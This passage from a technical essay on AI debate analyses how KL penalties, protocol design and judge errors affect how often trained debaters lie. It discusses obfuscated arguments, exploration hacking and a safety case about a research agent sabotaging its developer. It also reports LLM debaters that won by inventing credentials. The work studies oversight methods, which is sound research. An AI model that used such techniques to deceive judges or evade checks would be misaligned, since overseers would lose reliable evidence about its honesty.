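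Calculating the lying rate from the average margin can understate how often the debater lies. Suppose the judge favors the truth by 0.3 on 80% of questions and favors the lie by 0.2 on the rest, so the average margin is 0.2. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that lies 30% of the time, a margin of 0.2 on every question would give a lying rate of 5.5%. The actual rate is 2% on the first group and 76% on the second, or 17% overall.

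### Giving only the most probable answer

One could reply that residual lies are harmless because nobody has to sample from the model. If a debater lies 5.5% of the time, always outputting its most probable answer removes every lie. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) call this purification and studied it in poker programs in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*.

In a game with two answers, purification changes any lying rate below 50% to 0% and any rate above 50% to 100%. With the honest reference in the table above, this eliminates lying even when the judge favors the lie. With the dishonest reference, a debater that lied 55% of the time now always lies. In the example with two groups of questions, overall lying rises from 17% to 20%, because the debater now lies on every question where the judge favors the lie.

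With more than two possible outputs, purification depends on the probability of each output, not on the total probability of lying. In the example with 999 lies, the honest argument has a probability of 0.7% and each lie has about 0.1%, so purification makes a debater that lied 99% of the time completely honest. The opposite can happen when the truth has many wordings. If the reference divides 70% evenly among 100 honest wordings and puts 30% on a single lie, then with Δ/τ = 2 the debater lies 5.5% of the time. But each honest wording has a probability of about 0.9%, so the lie is the most probable output and purification makes the debater always lie.

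A safer method is to sample several responses and take the most common answer, ignoring differences in wording. If each response is false 5.5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 11 responses is false about once in 100,000 questions. But if the model lies on the same few questions every time, the majority answer to those questions will also be false.

Purification also makes a player predictable, which hurts the player when good play requires randomness. In the earlier game of matching pennies, Alice shows heads 23% of the time at τ = 0.1, which guarantees her an average payoff of about 0.77. If she always shows the likelier side, tails, Bob can reduce her payoff to zero by always showing heads. Similarly, if a critic can check only one of two calculations and always checks the first, a dishonest opponent will put the error in the second. A debater could still purify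 its initial answer but choose at random which claims to challenge. And if the developers deploy the model without a debate, no opponent can exploit a predictable answer.

The poker results are mixed. Ganzfried and colleagues won one of the two-player contests at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition with a purified program, which also beat a version of itself that dropped only actions with a probability below 15%. However, 15 of the 17 programs whose teams described their methods played fixed strategies, so few opponents were trying to exploit predictable play, whereas debaters in training adapt to each other. Ganzfried and colleagues also measured exploitability, the worst-case loss per hand, in a different form of poker. Purification reduced the exploitability of their own program from 464 to 350 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet), but raised a stronger program's from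 235 to 437.

They suggest that purification removes errors left over from solving a simplified version of poker, but also reveals more about a player's cards. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) notes that little theory explained why such methods worked so consistently. The argument for purification is clearer in the two-answer debate, because every lie there comes from the penalty and the Nash strategy involves no randomness.

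### Rare lies can still be costly

If developers do sample from the model, even a low rate can produce many lies. A debater that lies 0.8% of the time gives about 8,000 false answers to a million questions, and a long answer may contain several places to lie. The formula also doesn't include harm, so a lie about a vacation and a lie about a drug dose have the same probability if the margin, the temperature and the reference's odds are the same. If the lie about the dose does a thousand times as much damage, telling it 0.8% of the time does more expected harm than telling the vacation lie every time.

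Training also provides little incentive to match the optimal rate of lying exactly when that rate is low. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) includes a proof that a policy's penalized reward falls short of the maximum by the temperature times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. In the two-answer game at τ = 0.05, a debater that lies 1.6% of the time instead of the optimal 0.8% loses only about 0.00015 in penalized reward, equivalent to 1.5 wins in 10,000 debates. A trained model could easily lie twice as often as the formula predicts without a visible change in its reward. Developers would notice the extra lies sooner if they counted false answers to questions whose answers they already knew.

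## How exploitable is a KL-regularized equilibrium?

The odds formula gives a debater's lying rate only if we know its honesty margin, which nobody can calculate for most debates in natural language. Exploitability is easier to bound. One bound depends on how likely good play is under the references, and another depends on how exploitable the references are.

### A bound from the saddle point

Let (x, y) be the KL-regularized equilibrium and write the objective that both players share as

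F(x, y) = xᵀAy − τKL(x‖x₀) + τKL(y‖y₀).

Let x_N be a Nash strategy for Alice in the game without penalties, and let y_b be Bob's best exploit, the strategy that minimizes her payoff when she plays x. Her exploitability is v − xᵀAy_b. We can bound it in three steps.

1. At a saddle point, Alice can't raise F by switching to x_N and Bob can't lower it by switching to y_b. So F(x_N, y) ≤ F(x, y) ≤ F(x, y_b).
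2. Written out, the two ends of this chain give x_NᵀAy − τKL(x_N‖x₀) + τKL(y‖y₀) ≤ xᵀAy_b − τKL(x‖x₀) + τKL(y_b‖y₀).
3. A Nash strategy earns at least v against any opponent, so the inequality still holds with v in place of x_NᵀAy. Rearranging gives v − xᵀAy_b ≤ τ[KL(x_N‖x₀) + KL(y_b‖y₀) − KL(x‖x₀) − KL(y‖y₀)].

We can't calculate the last two divergences without knowing the equilibrium, but they only make the right-hand side smaller. Dropping them leaves

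Alice's exploitability ≤ τ[KL(x_N‖x₀) + KL(y_b‖y₀)].

If we use Alice's best response to y in place of x_N, the same steps bound the exploitability of the pair.

If Alice has n actions, Bob has m, and both references are uniform, no strategy's divergence exceeds ln n for Alice or ln m for Bob, so both bounds are at most τ(ln n + ln m). *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) uses this fact to choose a temperature τ that keeps the pair's exploitability below a target. It sets τ to a quarter of the target divided by ln n + ln m, and allows half of the target for errors from unfinished training. For a target of 0.01 and 1,000 actions each, τ is about 0.00018. With a million actions each, it is half that.

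*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives a related bound for games that need not be zero-sum. At a logit QRE, no player can gain more than τ times the logarithm of their number of actions by switching strategy. If training stops early, the bound gains a second term that depends on how far the strategies still are from the equilibrium. More training shrinks only this second term.

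Earlier bounds for non-uniform references depend on p, the reference's probability for its least likely action. Jacob and colleagues showed that piKL's error in a two-player zero-sum game is at most τ ln(1/p). *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound of τT ln(1/p) for a game with T moves and a penalty at each one. If a debate has 1,000 tokens and the reference gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, this bound is about 13,800τ, so guaranteeing an exploitability below 0.1 would take a temperature below 0.000007. For a single choice, the bound derived above is less demanding because it doesn't depend on the probabilities of actions that neither good play nor a good attack uses. A reference can give a nonsense answer a probability of one in a trillion without affecting it.

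### When the reference rarely finds the refutation

The first bound is larger when good play and good attacks are less likely under the references. If the reference argues honestly with total probability h, and all honest arguments are equally good Nash strategies, then KL(x_N‖x₀) is ln(1/h) for the Nash strategy closest to the reference. This value doesn't depend on how many ways the honest arguments can be worded. A reference that produces an honest argument once in a thousand attempts adds 6.9τ to the bound, and an equally rare refutation adds another 6.9τ.

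Alice's exploitability depends on Bob's reference because the penalty discourages him from using attacks that his reference rarely produces. She then has little reason to avoid lies that only those attacks would expose.

Suppose Alice can be honest or lie, and Bob can give an ordinary reply or a refutation. If Alice is honest, each debater wins half the time. If she lies, she wins 70% of the time against an ordinary reply and never wins against a refutation. Her only Nash strategy is honesty. The next table shows the equilibrium, found by solving the two players' formulas numerically, for τ = 0.1 and a reference in which Alice lies 30% of the time.

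| Bob's reference refutes | Bob refutes at equilibrium | Alice lies at equilibrium | Alice's exploitability | First bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 2 | 59% | 5% | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 1 time in 10 | 34% | 22% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 8% | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Only Bob's reference changes between the rows, yet Alice goes from lying rarely to lying most of the time. If Bob's reference were better at producing refutations, Alice would be more honest, even with her own reference and the judge unchanged.

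### A bound from the reference's own exploitability

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, studied game-playing programs that continue training during a game, starting from a strategy they have already learned. They asked how much harm the extra training could do if a penalty ties it to a fixed reference. Let ε be the exploitability of the reference pair and ‖A‖ the largest payoff in absolute value. They prove that the equilibrium's total divergence from the reference satisfies

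KL(x‖x₀) + KL(y‖y₀) ≤ ε/τ,

and that the exploitability of the equilibrium pair is at most

ε + ‖A‖√(4ε/τ).

The first result has been proved for a wider family of divergences. For KL divergence, a shorter proof repeats the steps of the earlier uniqueness proof, with the references in place of the second equilibrium.

1. By Alice's best-response formula, τ ln(x(a)/x₀(a)) equals (Ay)ₐ plus a constant. Multiply by x(a) − x₀(a) and add up over all actions. This gives τ[KL(x‖x₀) + KL(x₀‖x)] = (x − x₀)ᵀAy.
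2. The same steps for Bob give τ[KL(y‖y₀) + KL(y₀‖y)] = −xᵀA(y − y₀).
3. Add the two equations. The terms in xᵀAy cancel, leaving xᵀAy₀ − x₀ᵀAy on the right.
4. The first of these terms is at most Alice's best payoff against y₀, and the second is at least the worst payoff of x₀. Their difference is therefore at most ε. Divide by τ and drop the two divergences that have the reference first.

The second result follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions by √(2KL). Replacing y with y₀ therefore changes Alice's best payoff by at most ‖A‖√(2KL(y‖y₀)), and the same argument applies to Bob. Adding both changes to ε and using the first result gives the bound. Keeping the two divergences dropped in step 4 would reduce the 4 under the square root to 2.

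Jacob and colleagues' earlier bound on the divergence is the range of payoffs divided by τ, so it is the same for good and bad references. By contrast, the bound ε/τ is small when the reference already plays well.

The second bound is never below ε, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement over the reference. The equilibrium can even be slightly more exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1, suppose Bob's reference is uniform and Alice's plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each. The references have a joint exploitability of 0.010. At τ = 2 the equilibrium's exploitability is about 0.0108, because Bob now plays paper more often than scissors to exploit Alice's extra rock, and Alice could exploit that imbalance.

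Both theorems cover normal-form strategies, which assign a probability to each complete plan, and sequence-form strategies, which assign one to each sequence of a player's own moves. They don't cover behavioral strategies, which assign probabilities separately at each decision. A language model that samples one token at a time plays a behavioral strategy, so the theorems don't directly apply to a per-token penalty. Kubicek and colleagues note that similar methods still work surprisingly well with behavioral strategies in large games such as Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

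The exploitability theorem also assumes that both players train on the whole game. In one rock-paper-scissors experiment, Kubicek and colleagues retrained one player while treating the opponent's slightly biased play as fixed. A weaker penalty moved the player closer to always making the same move, which an opponent can fully exploit. A debater trained against a frozen opponent could have the same problem.

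### Comparing the two bounds

In the two-answer debate with τ = 0.1 and references that lie 30% of the time, each debater lies 5.5% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.2 × 0.055 = 0.011. Honesty is both the Nash strategy and the best response, so the first bound is 0.1 × 2 ln(1/0.7) = 0.071. The references have a joint exploitability of 0.12, so the second bound is 0.56, which is uninformative because no pair of strategies in this game has a joint exploitability above 0.4.

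The next table compares the bounds for the pair's exploitability. The rock-paper-scissors rows use references that both play rock 34% of the time.

| Game | Temperature | Actual exploitability | First bound | Second bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-answer debate | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.56 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.30 |

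A higher temperature raises the first bound because it allows play to fall further short of Nash play, but it lowers the second because it keeps the players closer to their references. Both bounds hold at once, so one can always use the smaller.

If the references are already a Nash equilibrium, the players have no reason to move away from them, so ε is zero and the second bound is zero at any temperature. With uniform references in rock-paper-scissors and τ = 0.1, the first bound in its usual form, τ(ln n + ln m), is still 0.22. One can reduce it to zero by choosing Bob's reference as his best exploit, but only if one already knows that the references are in equilibrium. The second bound is therefore most useful when the reference is a well-trained debater, while the first is usually better for a reference that has never trained on debate.

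### From exploitability to lying

A low exploitability limits lying only if lies cost enough. Let y\* be a Nash strategy for Bob, and suppose that every lie earns Alice at least Δ less than the value v against it. No honest argument earns more than v against y\*, so if she lies with probability p, she earns at most v − pΔ. Bob's best exploit hurts her at least as much as y\* does. Her exploitability is therefore at least pΔ, which gives

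lying rate ≤ exploitability/Δ.

The condition holds whenever honesty beats every lie by at least Δ against every opponent, as in the two-answer debate. There the inequality gives the exact lying rate, 0.011/0.2 = 5.5%. The condition can also hold when lies beat weak opponents. In the refutation game, lying wins against an ordinary reply but earns 0.5 less than the game's value against a Bob who always refutes. The inequality again gives the exact lying rate, 0.32/0.5 = 64%.

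A bound on exploitability alone can give a much weaker limit on lying than the odds formula does. For the two-answer debate, the first bound limits lying to 0.071/0.2 = 36%, which is higher than the references' rate of 30%. The bound is proportional to the temperature τ, whereas the actual lying rate falls exponentially as the temperature drops. In the earlier example with one honest argument, 999 lies, a uniform reference and Δ = 0.2, the first bound guarantees a lying rate below 1% only if τ is below about 0.00014. By the odds formula, τ = 0.017 is low enough, which is about 120 times higher.

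Without a margin, we can't infer anything about truth from low exploitability. If the judge picks winners by tossing a coin, every strategy has an exploitability of zero, including one that always lies. If the judge favors lies, two debaters who always lie can be at a Nash equilibrium while two honest debaters are exploitable.

Real debates would probably include questions of all these kinds. For a debater that answers many questions, exploitability is an average over them. Suppose lying lowers the debater's payoff by at least δ on all but a fraction φ of the questions. Even if the debater always lies on the remaining questions, its overall lying rate is at most φ + exploitability/δ. With an exploitability of 0.01, δ = 0.2 and φ = 5%, it lies at most 10% of the time.

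### A safety case that depends on equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build an argument for safety on the equilibrium of a debate game. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that developers can safely use a system in a particular setting. Theirs, written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example with false results. It rests on four claims:

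1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such equilibria, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in that setting.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. They offer the sketch to show which research is missing.

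A fixed KL penalty affects the first claim most directly, because the developers are then training toward the equilibrium of a different game. That equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium of the debate if its exploitability is within the safety case's tolerance, so the developers would have to show that the temperature is low enough for their reference policies.

The penalty also weakens some of the evidence for the first claim. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns, but returns also diminish at a KL-regularized equilibrium, however exploitable it is. In the refutation game, training would level off with Alice lying 64% of the time if Bob's reference refuted once in a thousand attempts.

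They also propose training Bob further while keeping Alice's policy fixed, then checking whether her reward drops. They intend this as a test for exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying some rewarding strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The test also measures exploitability, but only if the developers remove Bob's penalty. With the penalty, Bob is already playing his best response at equilibrium, so more training changes nothing and Alice still wins 59% of debates in the refutation game. Without it, Bob can learn to refute every time, and her win rate falls to 18%. Bob would still have to discover how valuable the refutation is, which could take many attempts if he starts from a reference that rarely produces it.

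The penalty does help with one part of the first claim. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that training hasn't settled at a local equilibrium, where each debater has only ruled out small changes to its policy. A zero-sum game with KL penalties has just one equilibrium, so if training could adjust the strategies directly, it would have no other equilibrium to settle at. However, training adjusts a neural network's weights, and it can still get stuck at weights that produce a poor strategy.

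For the second claim, the penalty can add errors on questions where the judge favors the truth. These errors belong to the second term of the bound φ + exploitability/δ. The safety case would need a proof that covers approximate equilibria at least as exploitable as the one the penalty produces. In the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a prover divides an argument into smaller claims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has a theorem about this protocol that covers every α-approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. Among other conditions, the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A debater under a penalty would also have to come within the tolerance α.

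On questions where the judge favors a lie, penalizing departures from an honest reference can reduce errors. The penalty could therefore bring the second claim closer to true, although it would move the first further from true.

Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium over whole policies, so a debater can be close to equilibrium on average and still always lie about certain topics. With an exploitability of 0.001 and a margin of 0.2 on every question, it could lie every time on 0.5% of questions. An agent with the same error rate would take 50 bad actions out of 10,000. For their fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible, so the deployment setting would have to withstand 50 coordinated acts of sabotage.

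## Which debate games reward honesty, and by how much?

A KL penalty can weaken honest play only if honesty is the best strategy without the penalty, which depends on the rules, the judge and the question. Theorists have proved that honesty is optimal in several kinds of debate, but some of their proofs guarantee it such a small advantage over dishonesty that even a moderate KL penalty cancels most of the incentive to be honest.

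### Debates that are too short for the truth

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simplified debate in which the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function of these features. Both debaters know every feature, and each states an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N, and the judge calculates the expected value of the function given the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins, and the margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from it. Debaters can't misreport a feature, because the judge could check it.

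If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater alone can reveal all of them. The judge then learns the exact answer whatever the opponent does, so only the true answer is optimal.

An honest debater can lose when the answer depends on many features. Suppose each of K features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether they all equal 1. If they all do, the honest debater has to reveal every one to prove it, while a liar only needs to waste turns on irrelevant features. If the honest debater runs out of turns with m features left to reveal, the judge gives the true answer a probability of only 1/2^m.

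We can turn this into a margin by allowing only the answers yes and no and treating the judge's final probability as the honest debater's chance of winning. This halves Kovařík and Carey's payoffs, which puts them on the same scale as the two-answer debate. The margin is 1/2^m − 1/2. The next table applies the odds formula to this margin, with τ = 0.1 and a reference that lies 30% of the time.

| Features left unrevealed | Judge's probability for the truth | Honesty margin | Probability of lying |
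| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | +0.5 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | −0.25 | 84% |

The judge in this model takes each revealed feature at face value and ignores why a debater chose to reveal it. A more suspicious judge might notice that one debater keeps changing the subject.

Short debates can also mislead the judge when each fact is only partial evidence. Kovařík and Carey show that if the facts are independent, each debater does best to present its strongest ones. Suppose that 20 facts each double the odds of the truth and three others each divide them by four. A judge who starts from even odds and hears all 23 facts would favor the truth by about 16,000 to 1. But if each debater can present only three facts, the judge hears three that double the odds and three that quarter them, and gives the truth a probability of 11%.

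They suggest swapping the order of the speakers as a test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But the test misses the failure in the table, where the liar can waste turns equally well in either position.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

More rounds don't help an honest debater who doesn't know what to say. In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew what to challenge because he could tell which half of the range had a false count. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains how a liar can exploit an opponent with limited computing power.

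Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice, debating Bob, claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but no publicly known method can factor a large enough number in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten again, and so on. After six rounds, the chance that Bob's interval contains a factor is one in a million.

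An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find, even if both know it has one. The researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and it arose unplanned in debate experiments.

Alice can win with this lie at any temperature, because no practical amount of training would teach Bob to factor x. The KL penalty is therefore not the cause, unlike in the refutation game, where Bob could learn to refute every lie once the developers removed his penalty.

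### Estimating where the lie might be

Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem by not asking Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the claim.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol calculates what these new probabilities imply for the original claim. Alice gains if his earlier estimate was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
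5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. After d levels, human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't reliably pick an interval where his estimate is far off. If Alice is honest and Bob disputes a true claim, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge. The stakes rise at each level, so what Alice gains when he does outweighs what she lost earlier.

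The protocol only works for stable arguments. An argument has stability s (ρ in the paper) if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most sε. A claim about what most studies show has s = 4 if two thirds of them support it. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has s = 100. If s is large, a dishonest Bob can defeat a true claim by slightly lowering his probability for every step. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, such as those that rest on long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't reward Alice for false ones.

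The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. In a finite zero-sum game where Alice can commit to a mixed strategy, committing first is equivalent for her to Nash play, since both maximize her payoff against her worst opponent. But the theorem treats each strategy as a single fixed program. Its proof builds Bob's program out of Alice's, and Bob needs more computation than she does. The bound on his computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, so q has to be small. The guarantee also requires Bob to be close to his best response, so it depends on how strongly a penalty keeps him near his reference.

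Suppose nearly all questions have a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions. Then at every approximate equilibrium with tolerance below ε/s^(d+1), Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The 5ε allows 2ε for questions without a suitable argument, ε for the limits of Bob's computation, and 2ε for the gap between an approximate equilibrium and an exact one. The original 2025 version of the theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

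The same quantity, 1/s^(d+1), is roughly the difference in payoff between an Alice who is always honest and one who always lies. With s = 4 and d = 3, it is 1/256, or about 0.004. With this as the honesty margin in the odds formula and a temperature of τ = 0.1, a debater whose reference policy lies 30% of the time still lies 29% of the time. Reducing that to below 1% would require τ to be about 0.001. To guarantee that 95% of answers are correct, ε must be 0.01, so each player's payoff must be within 0.00004 of its best.

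### Checking one subclaim at random

Four of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate also designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give these rules:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to her claim, or she loses.
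3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. It becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After d levels, the judge checks the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

Suppose Alice argues that most of a field's 99 papers support some assumption because 66 of them do. If most papers don't support it, then at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. If she had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she would lose as soon as she made the 50-paper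 argument.

The sensitivity s is the same number as in the stability condition. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is s, and Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her false answers would change the conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/s. The same reasoning applies at each level, so a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1/s^d. With s = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64, even though the full argument could contain almost a million subclaims (99³).

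An honest Alice always wins, as long as she can answer every subclaim and find an argument with low enough sensitivity. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for her, meaning she can't do better by lying, whatever Bob does. Bob's sampling rule guarantees him the same minimum chance against every Alice, on every question and not only on average. Li and colleagues describe this rule as dominant too, but a Bob who can recognize the false subclaim would do better to pick it directly.

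Even when honesty is dominant, its margin over lying can be small. The next table applies the odds formula to debates with three levels, again with τ = 0.1 and a reference that lies 30% of the time. It assumes that Bob catches lies only as often as the theorem guarantees, and that a win is worth 1 more than a loss.

| Papers that Alice says support her | Sensitivity s | Chance of catching a lie | Probability of lying |
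| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2 | 1 in 8 | 11% |
| Three quarters | 3 | 1 in 27 | 23% |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1 in 64 | 27% |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 30% |

Even these figures assume that Bob follows the sampling rule. If he is a trained model with his own penalty, he has little reason to learn it. When Alice lies 27% of the time and the rule catches 1 lie in 64, following it wins him only about 4 more debates in 1,000 than catching no lies would. At τ = 0.1 he would mostly choose subclaims as his reference does. Developers could avoid this by using an ordinary program to sample the subclaims, since calculating the weights is a standard optimization problem.

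### Scoring repeated runs

Repeating the protocol makes it much harder to get away with a lie. If Alice commits to one answer and Bob makes fresh random choices in each run, he catches a lie with 99% probability over 293 runs, since the chance that it escapes every run is (63/64)^293, or about 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that repetition catches lies, but they don't specify how to turn the results into a reward, and the margin depends on that choice.

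If Alice's reward is the average over all runs, repetition makes the reward less noisy but doesn't increase the margin between honesty and lying. An honest Alice averages 1 and a lying one averages 63/64, so the margin is still 1/64.

Adding up the rewards raises the margin to 293/64, or about 4.6, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by 293. The developers could have lowered the temperature without any repetition, and doing so also weakens the regularization toward the reference on questions where the judge favors a lie.

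A better rule gives Alice a single reward of 1 only if she wins every run. She always gets it if she is honest and gets it 1% of the time if she lies, so the margin is 0.99. At τ = 0.1, her probability of lying falls from 27% to about 1 in 47,000.

However, this rule works much less well if the judge makes even occasional mistakes. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in 1% of runs, at random. An honest Alice then wins all 293 runs only 5% of the time, the margin falls to 0.05, and the probability of lying rises to 20%. The developers can fix this by letting her lose up to four runs. An honest Alice then gets the reward 83% of the time and a lying one 13% of the time. The margin is 0.69, and the probability of lying is about 0.04%. But if the judge always misjudges the same subclaims, adding more runs won't reveal the errors.

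Hundreds of runs per question is a lot, but a different protocol couldn't reduce the number by much. Li and colleagues prove that any method that can obtain human judgments, but has no information about how people reach them, needs on the order of s^d judgments. In this example, being right 99% of the time takes at least 63 judgments, even with an honest Bob helping the judge.

### Learning what convinces the judge

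These theorems describe optimal strategies, but debaters first have to discover them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies how many wrong answers debaters give while they learn how the judge decides. In each round, the debaters get a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and receive the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer.

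Let M be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, there are problems in which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kM. A randomized strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kM in any problem.

In ordinary online learning, the learner is shown an answer after each round, and that answer is sometimes wrong. A good algorithm's error rate approaches the error rate of this feedback. Debate doesn't have this guarantee. For example, suppose M = 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds. An ordinary learner could eventually get its error rate close to 1%. For debate, the upper bound is 16,000 mistakes, which is uninformative because there are only 10,000 rounds.

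These bounds apply to debaters who cooperate to find the truth. Lechner and colleagues construct a game in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, but opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, even if each minimizes its regret (the number of debates it lost but could have won).

In another debate game, the result depends on what the opponent tries to minimize. If the opponent minimizes only its worst-case losses, it has no reason to argue well, because a proposer with irrefutable arguments would beat it every time. An opponent that goes along with false answers then counts as optimal. The proposer's expected number of losses is at most 1.5, but the expected number of wrong answers is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. If the opponent minimizes regret instead, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5. A proposer that almost always wins may therefore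 have a weak opponent. These results come from worst-case constructions, so we can't use them to estimate how often real debates go wrong in this way.

### Debates between language models

Experiments can measure the honesty margin directly. If two copies of a model defend opposite answers under symmetric rules, the margin is the honest side's win rate minus one half. The 2018 experiment used debates about handwritten digits, which are easier to judge than debates in natural language. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time, so the margin was 0.39. With that margin, τ = 0.1 and a reference that lies 30% of the time, the odds formula gives a lying rate of 0.9%.

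*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) studied debates about difficult reading comprehension questions. Two debaters read a text and defended opposite answers, and a judge who hadn't seen the text chose between them. All three were Qwen2.5 models. The team evolved the prompts that told the debaters how to argue, without changing the models' weights. They started with 35 prompts in seven categories, such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they kept the half of each category's prompts that won most and had a model write variations on them.

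One study measured the judge's accuracy, which equals the honest side's win rate, in debates between two copies of the same debater. Prompts that won more debates also led to higher accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892 for the smallest model. This suggests that the honest side's advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. But the test used only ten questions. One of the seven prompt categories was also deliberately bad, so part of the correlation may only reflect that incoherent arguments lose debates and don't help the judge.

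Debaters can have a high win rate with the true answer while defending it dishonestly. In a run with 100 questions, rationality prompts led early, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The evolved deception prompts told the debater to pose as a leading authority and to claim that experts broadly agree. Since every prompt had to defend true and false answers equally often, a debater could win by defending the truth with invented credentials. If the judge rewards this, the margin for honest arguments is negative even though the margin for true answers is positive.

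Reedi and colleagues also compared competing prompts with cooperating pairs, which they scored on how often the pair led the judge to the right answer. The cooperating pairs often did better on the training questions, but the competing prompts usually lost less accuracy on new questions, where they often matched or beat the pairs. So cooperation didn't have the advantage here that it has in some of Lechner and colleagues' constructed games.

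*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The team first asked each model every question several times in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which all four gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other in every pairing, with three turns each and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

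All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own earlier answers. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions have no agreed right answers, so the result concerns sincerity rather than truth. The judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions, since in repeated debates on the same question it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. When a separate model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

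The rules and the debaters' skill also affected who won. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings, the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey describe. o3 won more than 70% of its debates when both sides spoke at the same time, so a strong debater with a false answer might beat a weaker one with the true answer.

Carro and colleagues also described to each model a judge whose views conflicted with the model's, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their earlier answers when no judge was described.

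## When a debater varies its answer, is it uncertain or lying at random?

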